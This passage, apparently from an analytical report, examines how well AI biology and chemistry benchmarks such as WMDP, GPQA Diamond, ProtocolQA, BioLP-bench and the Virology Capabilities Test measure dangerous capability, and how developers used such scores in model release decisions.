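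Some of these crossings happened without reasoning training. GPT-4 had already scored about 82% on WMDP, well above the 60% baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, reasoning models were the first to reach expert level. The testing company Vals AI ran well over a hundred models on it, and its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard gives 30.6% for GPT-3.5, 50.3% for the first version of GPT-4o, 73.2% for o1 and 84.1% for o3. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields with web access. o1 passed the expert score in late 2024. GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training of this kind, barely reached it in April 2025 with 65.4%, so reasoning training seems to have brought models to expert level some months earlier.

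The date when models passed experts also depends heavily on which expert score is used. LabIndex, a reference site on AI tests, lists 65% for experts in their own field, 74% after discounting their clear mistakes, and 81.3% for experts on the Diamond subset. The last figure is high partly because the test's designers chose Diamond questions that expert validators had answered correctly. A model has to reach o3's level to beat that figure, which moves the date from late 2024 to spring 2025. Claims that models have "overtaken PhDs" on a test are therefore less precise than they sound, even when the model's score is not in doubt.

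### Prompted and trained reasoning

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences between the models. A better comparison varies only how much one model reasons. Justen made two such comparisons and got different results.

Justen found that telling models to think step by step did not substantially improve their scores over simply asking the question. This was unexpected, because such prompts had helped a lot on mathematics problems. Scores usually did rise when Justen let o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for longer, as their developers had trained them to do.

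One possible explanation is that recent chat models already reason through questions that seem to need it, so the instruction adds nothing. Another is that many biology questions depend on a single fact, and a model that lacks the fact can't work it out by reasoning. LitQA2 fits the second explanation, because looking up the right paper helps much more than reasoning does. Meta found that scores rose sharply when models could search a collection of the papers behind the questions. Justen's results don't show which explanation matters more.

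The company Vals AI tells every model to reason step by step, and has tested several models with extended reasoning both on and off. Any difference between the two settings therefore reflects what trained reasoning adds beyond the prompt. The table also gives the average amount of text per question in tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text.

| Model | Score with extended reasoning off | Score with it on | Tokens per question, off | Tokens per question, on |
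|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | 1,760 | 13,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.0% | 76.3% | 1,860 | 2,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1,960 | 10,490 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | 2,490 | 9,400 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% | 2,880 | 6,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% | 6,370 | 6,290 |

Reasoning raised scores in five of the six pairs, by 4 to 23 points. A six-point gap is about 12 questions, which could be luck for one model but is unlikely to be for five. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the exception, wrote just as much with reasoning switched off. It had apparently learned to reason at length either way, so this pair is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

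These figures probably understate the effect of reasoning training, because switching the reasoning off doesn't undo the training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher without extended reasoning than o1 did with it. The figures also reflect performance in physics and chemistry more than in biology, which accounts for few of the questions.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) reports an experiment that does vary the training. The researchers trained one model, ether0, to imitate worked solutions to chemistry problems, and trained another with identical settings on only the answers from those solutions. The model trained on the reasoning did better on most of the tasks.

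Reasoning doesn't help every model on every subject. Meta's report describes Code World Model, a fairly small model trained for programming that normally runs with an instruction to reason before it answers. Meta found that the model did better on written biology and chemistry questions without that instruction, and tested it that way. A model that has learned to reason about code may gain little from reasoning about a pathogen it has hardly read about.

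### WMDP and GPQA in 2026

Meta compared Code World Model with three other models that anyone can download. Only gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length, and Meta set it to its highest reasoning level.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 17.3 |
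| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 13.5 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP's biology questions, with a margin of error of nearly two points on each score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, another written test, Maverick scored 27.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. A developer who looked only at WMDP would have concluded that the two models posed about the same risk in biology. These scores don't establish whether gpt-oss-120b would also help a person more in a laboratory.

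GPQA lasted longer than WMDP but is now saturated too. Twenty-six models on the Vals AI leaderboard score above 90%, and the company has stopped running new models on the test for that reason. Artificial Analysis gives the top score as 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the questions (about 16 of the 198) may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra got only about seven questions wrong, so if that estimate is right, it matched the answer key on at least nine or so invalid questions, compared with the four expected from blind guessing. The last few points of its score would then mostly reflect agreement with the key rather than knowledge.

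Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and argues that the approach behind it is obsolete. That approach was to write text-only questions that are easy to grade, that experts can answer within a few hours, and that experts still answer better than AI. The essay suggests giving up at least one of these features, for example by using images, setting much longer tasks, accepting answers that need human judgement, or posing problems that no expert can solve. All of these take more time and money, which weakens the main argument for using a knowledge test as a proxy.

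World-Class Biology, a newer test from SecureBio, has 96 questions about research scenarios that call for written answers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first downloadable model, with 12 other open models on this test. The best of them, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%, while biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%. The test can still measure progress well beyond the experts' average, but it can't rule out dangerous capability as simply as WMDP once did, because all the leading open models now outscore the experts who would be needed to do the real work.

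### Chemistry

Developers publish far fewer results for chemistry than for biology. All four of Meta's models scored lower on WMDP's chemistry questions than on its biology questions, by about ten points or more. Neither Meta nor Reflection AI explains the gap, but two explanations seem plausible.

The models may know less of the chemistry material. The chemistry questions cover general chemistry and practical matters such as obtaining and purifying materials, and textbooks may barely cover some of these topics. The sources of many of the biology questions, however, were probably in the models' training data. Alternatively, the chemistry questions may require more calculation and deduction. In that case, reasoning should narrow the gap, because it helps most with such questions.

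Meta's results show no sign of this. The gap is 13.0 points for gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length, and 9.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, which didn't. Refusals explain little of the gap. Meta reports that gpt-oss-120b declined 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and its score on the rest would be about 74.6%. That slightly favours missing knowledge as the explanation. But the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and with only 408 questions, each chemistry score has a margin of error of more than four points. Running one model on the chemistry questions with reasoning on and off would be a far better test.

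Reflection AI tested more models in chemistry, but its method can't show the effect of reasoning. It followed WMDP's original method, which takes each model's most probable answer letter before the model can write anything. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 at the top and Beam at 62.4%. Reflection AI concluded that Beam "displays limited WMDP-related capabilities". The test is weak grounds for ruling out those capabilities, because anyone who downloads Beam can let it reason, as the company did in its own biology tests at the highest available setting. The method is reasonable for comparing what models can recall without reasoning, but it may underestimate what a user could get from them.

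Other chemistry tests show that the effect of reasoning depends heavily on the kind of question. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, cite results on ChemBench, a broad, mostly multiple-choice chemistry test, where GPT-4o scored 61% and o1 scored 64%. Their own test, ChemIQ, has 816 questions generated by a computer program. Models must write short answers, so they can't succeed by eliminating implausible options. Reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek scored between 50% and 57% at their highest settings, while ordinary models from the same companies scored between 3% and 7%.

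ChemIQ mostly tests whether a model understands the structure of molecules, which the questions give as strings of letters and symbols. In one kind of question, the model has to find the shortest path between two atoms. When the molecules were in standard notation, GPT-4o got 11% of these right and o3-mini got 89%. In another, the model has to match up the atoms in two different strings that describe the same molecule. GPT-4o got none of these right and o3-mini got 52%. The questions contain all the information needed, so the difficulty is keeping track of many small steps, and a model that can write those steps down has an advantage.

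Runcie and colleagues also varied how much reasoning o3-mini and Google's Gemini models could do. More reasoning improved results on every kind of question, though Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing from the three largest reasoning allowances. This is a stronger test of reasoning than comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini, because the model stays the same. The ChemBench and ChemIQ results suggest that, depending on the test chosen, an evaluator could report almost any effect of reasoning on "chemistry" between three and about fifty points.

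*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found a similar split within individual topics. The researchers wrote separate questions about the facts and the reasoning that an AI agent would need for tasks in chemistry and materials science. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b tied on the factual questions for two of the tasks, with scores of 0.88 to 0.90 out of 1. On working out a molecule's structure from measurements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew most of the relevant facts, scoring 0.81, but scored only 0.31 on the reasoning questions. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on the facts and 0.14 on the reasoning.

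None of these broader chemistry tests measures how much a model would help with a weapon, but they are a reason not to treat WMDP's chemistry score as a summary of what reasoning models can do in chemistry. A model could get much better at working with molecules while its score on a multiple-choice test of facts hardly changed.

### Weak models and crowded leaderboards

Repeated tests are most informative when models are weak and their scores are far apart. GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. Corrected for guessing, that score corresponds to knowing about 7% of the answers. GPT-3.5 plainly lacks knowledge that GPT-4o partly has and o3 largely has, and no plausible margin of error would reverse the order of the three models. The low score is also evidence that GPT-3.5 could not explain this kind of science.

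Even here, someone has to check that a low score reflects ignorance rather than a marking error. Laguna M.1 scored 27.0% on the same test, using about 17,700 tokens per question, while Laguna XS.2, from the same family, scored 55.1%. Vals AI marks answers by searching for a set phrase such as "answer is (C)", so a model that reasons well but words its conclusion differently would get no credit. It is unclear whether this happened to Laguna M.1. Reflection AI found this kind of problem in its own tests, where some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions and the marking program treated their clear answers as missing.

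Refusals can distort comparisons between generations in the same direction. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b refused 3% to 4% of the questions on two of Meta's own biology tests, although refusals were low overall. A new model that knows more than its predecessor but refuses more often can get a lower score, and its developer could mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge. Correcting the score for refusals helps, but two models that refuse different questions have then in effect taken different tests. Even a few refusals can change a ranking. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions and came eighth of the 13 models, but it rose to sixth when refusals were left out.

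The order of the leading models means much less. A score of 94% on 198 questions has a margin of error of a little over three points either way. The 26 models above 90% on the Vals AI leaderboard are within 5.3 points of one another, a difference of ten or eleven questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads GPT-5.6 Sol by the equivalent of half a question.

The best models can score almost the same on a test even when their scores are well below 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, SecureBio's questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, the top five models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 60% and 61%. Beam came first, but it ranked eighth on SecureBio's test of general molecular biology and eleventh on a task of designing DNA fragments with software. A company could therefore choose a test to support describing Beam as the most capable open model in biology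 or as one of the less capable.

Longer tests would reduce the margin of error, and so would dropping the questions that every model now gets right. The hard questions that remained would be the kind that Ellison and colleagues think is relevant to real-world risk. Neither change would remove range restriction. Among models this similar, even a perfectly measured difference in test scores may do little to predict which one would be more useful to a person in a laboratory.

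## Protocol-troubleshooting tests

Protocol-troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, so they should be a better guide to practical help than a quiz about facts. They can also distinguish models that score the same on a quiz. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were level on WMDP's biology questions, but when Meta gave them a troubleshooting test called BioLP-bench, gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% and Maverick 15.9%. However, different troubleshooting tests can give very different impressions of the same model.

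### How the tests work

ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios belong to LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions that the research organisation FutureHouse released in July 2024. For ProtocolQA, the designers took published laboratory protocols and changed or removed a step. The model reads the faulty protocol and a description of the result, then picks the correction from a list. Human experts scored 79%. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) reports that the experts could use any tool they had except AI chatbots, whereas the models had no tools.

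Ho and Berg doubt that these planted errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

The 41 DNA-joining puzzles in Cloning Scenarios are also multiple choice. They contain no faulty protocol, so the test measures planning more than troubleshooting. Rodriques expected each puzzle to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and thought high accuracy would probably show that a model was useful to such a person. The experts' score of 60% may understate their ability, because many of them didn't think the puzzles were worth the time. Some models couldn't solve any of the puzzles but still beat chance by skipping the hard ones and guessing at the easier ones.

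Justen found that the best models had passed 60% by April 2025. Other models took longer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 45% for Grok 4, released in 2025, and 67% for Grok 4.20. Grok 4.20's lead over the experts amounts to about three of the 41 puzzles. The card's text still describes Grok 4.20 as worse than people on this test.

Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) uses protocols for 11 common techniques, each altered to include a mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes. The model has to identify the mistake in a written answer, which another language model marks. The expert baseline is 38.4%, but the experts were graduate students because Ivanov couldn't afford scientists with PhDs.

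SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical work in virology, some with images, and AI Frontiers reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop it. The developers aimed for questions that a web search can't answer. To get a question right, a model has to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Experts with internet access scored 22.1%.

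If these tests were about baking, ProtocolQA would give a bread recipe with the rising time cut short, state that the loaf came out dense, and offer several corrections. BioLP-bench would give a recipe with ten times the right amount of salt and a few harmless changes, such as a differently shaped tin, and the model would have to write down which change ruined the bread. VCT would describe an odd loaf, perhaps with a photograph, and the model would have to tick every true statement about it.

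### ProtocolQA against BioLP-bench

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench both measure whether a model can find a fault in a protocol, so roughly the same models should do well on both. In 2024, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProtocolQA (53% versus 48%) but more than twice as high on BioLP-bench (17% versus 7.1%). Ivanov considered such results highly inconsistent and worried that the tests might not measure what people think they measure.

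The table gives each score as a share of the experts' score. Random guessing gets about 20% of ProtocolQA questions right but almost none of BioLP-bench's. The fourth column therefore corrects both the models' and the experts' ProtocolQA scores for guessing.

| Model | ProtocolQA score | Share of experts' score | Share after correcting for guessing | BioLP-bench score | Share of experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
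| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 47% | 7.1% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 67% | 56% | 17% | 44% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 103% | 103% | 36% | 94% |

GPT-4o came much closer to the experts' scores on ProtocolQA than on BioLP-bench, and guessing explains about half of that difference. o1-preview, the first reasoning model, scored close to the experts on both. It gained 28 percentage points over GPT-4o on ProtocolQA and 19 on BioLP-bench. As a share of the expert score, however, its gain was larger on BioLP-bench (about half) than on ProtocolQA (about a third).

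The size of the ProtocolQA gain is uncertain because the scores come from different runs. When OpenAI ran the test itself, GPT-4o scored 57%, a near-final version of o1-preview scored 74.5%, and the final version scored 81%. The models also differ in ways other than their reasoning training.

One reply to Ivanov is that BioLP-bench is about twice as hard as ProtocolQA. The experts and o1-preview both scored about half as much on it, so their results would be consistent. The two groups of experts also differed in training, and perhaps in how much time they had. This reply is a good explanation of o1-preview's results, but Ivanov's example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o.

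A rough calculation suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain that comparison. Suppose moving to a harder test divides every model's odds of a correct answer by the same number. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4o's odds on ProtocolQA were about 1.3 times those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ratio would then be the same on BioLP-bench, and GPT-4o would have scored about 9% instead of its actual 17%. But luck could account for much of the difference. The version of ProtocolQA that Meta ran has only 82 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

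Meta's results are harder to attribute to chance. On Meta's own 400-question multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, Qwen3-Coder scored 51.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 50.3%. On BioLP-bench, gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% and Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5%, with margins of error of about three points or less. As in 2024, two models with similar scores on a multiple-choice test of protocols scored very differently when they had to find and write down the mistake.

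Scores on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench can move in opposite directions even between successive versions of one model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares two reasoning models, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. The newer model's score rose from 76% to 79% on ProtocolQA and from 60% to 61% on VCT, but fell from 47% to 37% on BioLP-bench, from well above the experts' score to slightly below it. Refusals probably don't explain the drop, because xAI had removed its safeguards for these tests. The company left BioLP-bench out of its results for Grok 4.20.

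SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* shows a similar split. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the score on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, but the score on a version of ProtocolQA in which the model has to write down the most important mistake in a protocol fell from 87.0% to 79.6%.

A list of options may help a model by pointing to the step that matters. BioLP-bench gives no such hint, and a model that flags anything unusual can mistake its harmless changes for errors. Checking each step in turn should help with that, which would fit the large gain for o1-preview. But written answers aren't always harder. Ho and Berg note that VCT's written version was easier for models than the version in which they select every correct statement. Measuring the effect of the format would require giving several models the same faulty protocols with and without a list of options.

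### Models against virologists

A VCT score can look low because an answer counts as correct only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, that person gets all five right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵), which is about what the expert virologists scored. Judging 85% of the statements correctly would give a score of 44%, about the same as o3's 43.8%. A model can therefore double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

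On another set of Meta's questions, about laboratory work with biological agents, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on the questions with one correct answer and 42.2% on those with several. The gap suggests how much the format matters, though part of it may come from content, since the two groups contain different questions. Strict marking may still be fair, because a real procedure can also fail from one mistake.

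The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reports that o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. The researchers scored o3 on the same questions that each expert had answered, which is fairer than comparing averages because nobody loses marks for questions outside their field. But an expert who answered only a few questions has a very uncertain score, so o3 may have beaten some of them by luck.

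Models first outscored the experts without reasoning training. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, ahead of 75% of the experts. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT scores, lists o1 at 35% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31%. The first reasoning models hardly improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first large gain came with o3 in April 2025.

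On BioLP-bench, by contrast, the first reasoning model doubled the score. VCT may depend more on knowledge that few people write down, which reasoning can't supply, while BioLP-bench gives the model a whole protocol to check. This is only a guess, because the tests also differ in subject, format and marking.

VCT and BioLP-bench also differ in how models compare with experts. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes GPT-4o as matching the median virologist on VCT. On BioLP-bench, the same model got less than half the graduate students' score. In the summer of 2024, an evaluator could have used the VCT result to argue that models already gave expert-level help with laboratory work, or the BioLP-bench result to argue that they were far from it.

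However, VCT didn't exist in the summer of 2024. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* points out that public models had passed the experts many months before the test could confirm it. So there was never a time when a leading model's low VCT score could reassure anyone, as low WMDP scores once did for weaker models.

### GPT-5.5 and the effect of refusals

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It ran the later version on VCT and two tests that SecureBio modelled on VCT: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers standard laboratory methods. It also tested the later version on World-Class Biology, where SecureBio marks written answers against lists of points they must or must not contain.

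The table gives GPT-5.5's results. Its last column uses refusal-corrected scores, which count only the questions that a model did not decline to answer.

| Test | Typical expert | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's refusals | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
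| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World-Class Biology | Under 14% | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who took these tests, except one who answered only two questions on World-Class Biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore every expert on VCT. The result covers only the experts in SecureBio's sample, many of whom answered only some of the questions, so some virologists might still do better.

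Refusals make the comparisons with other models much less certain. The version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test that Meta ran has 100 questions. At that length, Claude Opus 4's higher score would be based on fewer than ten questions, which may not be typical of the test. SecureBio's results therefore can't establish whether Claude Opus 4 knows more than GPT-5.5 about this kind of work.

On World-Class Biology, the ranking of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 depends on how one counts refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, but about 48% if refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. The lower GPT-5.4 score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, but the higher one is more relevant to ruling out danger because a determined user may find a way around the refusals.

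Some models that anyone can download do nearly as well on these tests. In Reflection AI's comparison, the best of them came within about four points of GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Refusals and filters offer little lasting protection in such models, because users can retrain the models.

Later models score higher on VCT. SpaceXAI reports 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. It ran the test itself, so part of the 15-point lead over GPT-5.5 may come from a different set-up. Scores can also vary widely with the choice of questions and product. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports VCT results only for the text questions, on which Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer API and 71% in the consumer product. On BioLP-bench, the consumer version scored slightly lower than the API version, at 44% against 47%.

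Models still have some room to improve on VCT. On Justen's scale, where 0 is the experts' score and 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5.5 reaches 0.38, compared with 0.28 for o3 a year earlier. The highest meaningful score may be well below 1. SecureBio describes each question as reflecting the consensus of a few virologists, and Ho and Berg think some questions are close to the limit of what experts can agree on. A model that disagrees with the answer key on such a question could be right.

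### Writing protocols, and the gap in chemistry

A person at a bench might want a model to write a protocol, or adapt a published one to the equipment they have, as well as find faults. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), from the laboratory-software company Benchling, tests how well models adapt published protocols, using 149 tasks based on 96 protocols from nine areas of biology. In each task, a scientist asks in ordinary language for a protocol to be extended or changed, and the model writes an answer and explains its reasons. GPT-5.6 Terra marks the answer against one criterion at a time. Benchling tried two different models as markers and found no significant difference in the scores.

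This design avoids the multiple-choice format and the planted error, but the protocols are still public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a troubleshooting test for which OpenAI had scientists write down procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from many companies, also reported in 2025 that models working alone did better than experts on benchmark questions and laboratory protocols. The institute doesn't always name the models it tests. Ho and Berg note that it evaluated five in May 2024 without naming them, which makes it impossible to compare those results with the models' scores on other tests.

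Cai reports that his team tested AI-written protocols in a real laboratory and confirmed that they worked. This is better evidence than another language model's grade, which may be high for a protocol that reads well but fails in practice. The test shows that the instructions were sound, but not that a beginner could have followed them.

Developers have not adopted any chemistry troubleshooting test as widely as VCT. *K-Bench* (2026), which reviews tests of scientific work, lists ChemReason-Bench as the equivalent for experimental chemistry. Meta, xAI and SpaceXAI all report troubleshooting scores for biology, but for chemistry they report only WMDP.

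Grok 4.20 scored 90% on WMDP's chemistry questions, more than double the 43% that xAI gives for human experts. In biology, an evaluator can check whether a model with such a score is also good at working out why a procedure failed. The published results don't allow that check in chemistry, so a high chemistry score is even harder to interpret.

### A better proxy or a harder quiz

The expert baselines give reason to doubt how well VCT scores measure practical usefulness. Working virologists get their experiments to succeed, yet they averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialties. Either the questions are stricter than laboratory work requires, or virologists rely on things the test leaves out, such as manual skill, help from colleagues and the chance to try again. A model that scores twice as high as they do therefore isn't necessarily twice as useful.

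VCT's main advantage over WMDP is that it tests tacit knowledge. A virologist may know from experience how cells look when a step has gone wrong, and can put that into words for a test question even if no textbook mentions it. For this reason, Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. Like other written tests, though, VCT doesn't test somatic knowledge.

Experts also write the questions, so the model starts with an accurate description of the problem, which a beginner may not be able to give. Hong and colleagues suggested this as one reason AI helped the novices in their laboratory trial less than many experts had expected.

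Judging the answer can be just as difficult. Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions of GPT-5.5 and were mostly impressed by its knowledge and experimental plans. But it misread some publications and kept defending a false conclusion until someone pointed out the mistake. A specialist can catch such an error, but a beginner might have spent weeks acting on it.

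The scores could also be too low because the tests don't include a user, so a model gets no credit for asking about a missing detail or revising its diagnosis after a quick check.

SecureBio's scientists expected GPT-5.5 to help experienced people more than novices, partly because it tended to give general direction and leave out practical detail. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also found that the newer model gave experts meaningful help, although it still needed human input. Troubleshooting scores may therefore be a better proxy for help to trained people than to novices, because trained people can describe a problem properly and recognise a bad answer.

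The VCT paper argues that expert-level troubleshooting of sensitive methods should count as a technology with serious potential for misuse. It proposes excluding this capability from public models and giving vetted researchers access. This precautionary argument doesn't depend on knowing how much a model with a given score improves a novice's chances of success. According to the Center for AI Safety, xAI added safeguards to its models because of the VCT results. In its Grok 4 document, xAI nevertheless described a high score as a sign of greater capability and "not necessarily increased risk".

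The results so far support using several troubleshooting tests together, including at least one with written answers, rather than treating any one of them as a measure of practical help, since a model can improve on one and get worse on another. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply how much the expert wording matters. They could have beginners describe failed but harmless experiments in their own words, then compare the models' answers with those they give when a specialist describes the same failures.

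## Developers' own evaluations at release, from o1-preview onwards

Large developers publish system cards, which report a model's safety tests and explain how the results informed decisions about its release. OpenAI's cards are especially useful for comparing kinds of test because the company has given many of the same biology questions to successive models since o1-preview in September 2024.

### The o1-preview decision

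OpenAI rates its models under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework. The 2024 version had four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model was Medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known biological or chemical threat. It was High if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one. OpenAI could release a Medium model straight away, but a High model only after adding safeguards that brought the risk down to Medium.

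OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium and had good evidence that the model could help experts. Biologists with PhDs compared its answers to long questions about biological threats with some of the best answers from human experts for OpenAI, and judged o1-preview more accurate 72% of the time. GPT-4o's answers were judged more accurate 51.5% of the time, which put it about level with the human experts. These figures are for versions without safety training, because the versions with it refused some parts of the test.

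OpenAI concluded that the model could not enable novices to create a biological threat, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was still developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so its published evidence on practical skills came from three multiple-choice tests: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and a quiz on tacit knowledge.

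OpenAI created the tacit-knowledge quiz with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published the questions. They cover details that people normally learn only by working in the field or trying a procedure themselves. On all three tests, each model answered every question 32 times, and OpenAI graded its most common answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview before safety training | o1-preview after safety training | Expert score published at the time |
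|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% (81% for the final version) | 79% |
| Tacit-knowledge quiz | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | None |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 60% |

Righetti wanted to see a clear failure on an easy test, but thought o1-preview had clearly fallen short of experts on only one of the three tests. OpenAI did not mention that the model had matched experts on ProtocolQA. The model scored 69.1% on the tacit-knowledge quiz, but nobody outside the company could tell whether that was good or bad. Righetti added that an average could hide large differences between pathogens. A model that scored 90% on one pathogen and 40% on another would look mediocre, even though an attacker would need help with only one.

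The clear gap between o1-preview and the experts was on Cloning Scenarios, though Righetti found it odd that four of the five model versions OpenAI tested had exactly the same score. This is less surprising given that OpenAI used only 33 questions, so each was worth three percentage points and 39.4% is 13 correct answers. The score has a margin of error of about 17 points, and the gap is only about seven questions. The experts also had specialised DNA software, which o1-preview did not. A month later, the US government's AI Safety Institute gave the model such software and found no clear effect on this test, which slightly strengthens OpenAI's result.

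Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough for outsiders to check its reasoning. But he could not tell from the tests whether o1-preview's risk was High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right. In the trial by Hong and colleagues a year later, novices with stronger models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory sequence than novices without AI. But its argument about hands-on skills hardly depended on the tests. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, and no model can replace that skill, then no written test score could justify rating a model High. OpenAI repeated this argument for o1 in December 2024 but left it out of its summary for the next model in this series, in February 2025.

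### ProtocolQA with and without options

In December 2024, OpenAI published the expert scores that Righetti had found missing. The median expert scored 57% on the tacit-knowledge quiz, and the experts' consensus score was 80%. o1-preview had therefore scored above the median expert when OpenAI released it, as had GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low.

OpenAI also made ProtocolQA harder by removing the list of possible answers, so models had to write down how to fix the faulty procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on the new version. o1-preview scored below that median, although it had matched the experts on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI no longer listed Cloning Scenarios, the only one of the three original tests with a clear gap, among its tests.

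The new ProtocolQA allowed a nearly direct test of how much the answer format matters, because the multiple-choice and written versions used the same 108 faulty protocols. The results suggest that a list of options helps models more than it helps experts, but this is uncertain because different experts took the two versions and written answers are harder to mark.

The table shows results on the tacit-knowledge quiz and the written version of ProtocolQA for later releases. The last two rows are based on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The 63% figure is the 80th percentile of expert scores on the quiz, meaning about four in five experts scored no higher.

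| Release | OpenAI's rating | Tacit-knowledge quiz | ProtocolQA with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Medium | Above the median expert (57%), below the consensus (80%) | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | 72% with web access, 68% without | 28% with web access, 27% without |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High | Between 63% and 80% | Up to 43%, later revised downwards |
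| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Between 63% and 80% | Highest of the models tested, but below 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | High | Above 80% if refusals count as correct, otherwise below | Below the consensus (54%) |

The contrast is clearest for deep research, a product built on an early version of o3 that searches the web and writes reports. With web access, it scored 90% on WMDP's biology questions and did better than at least four in five experts on the tacit-knowledge quiz, but it scored well below the median expert on the written version of ProtocolQA. An evaluator who saw only the first two results would have thought that few specialists could match it.

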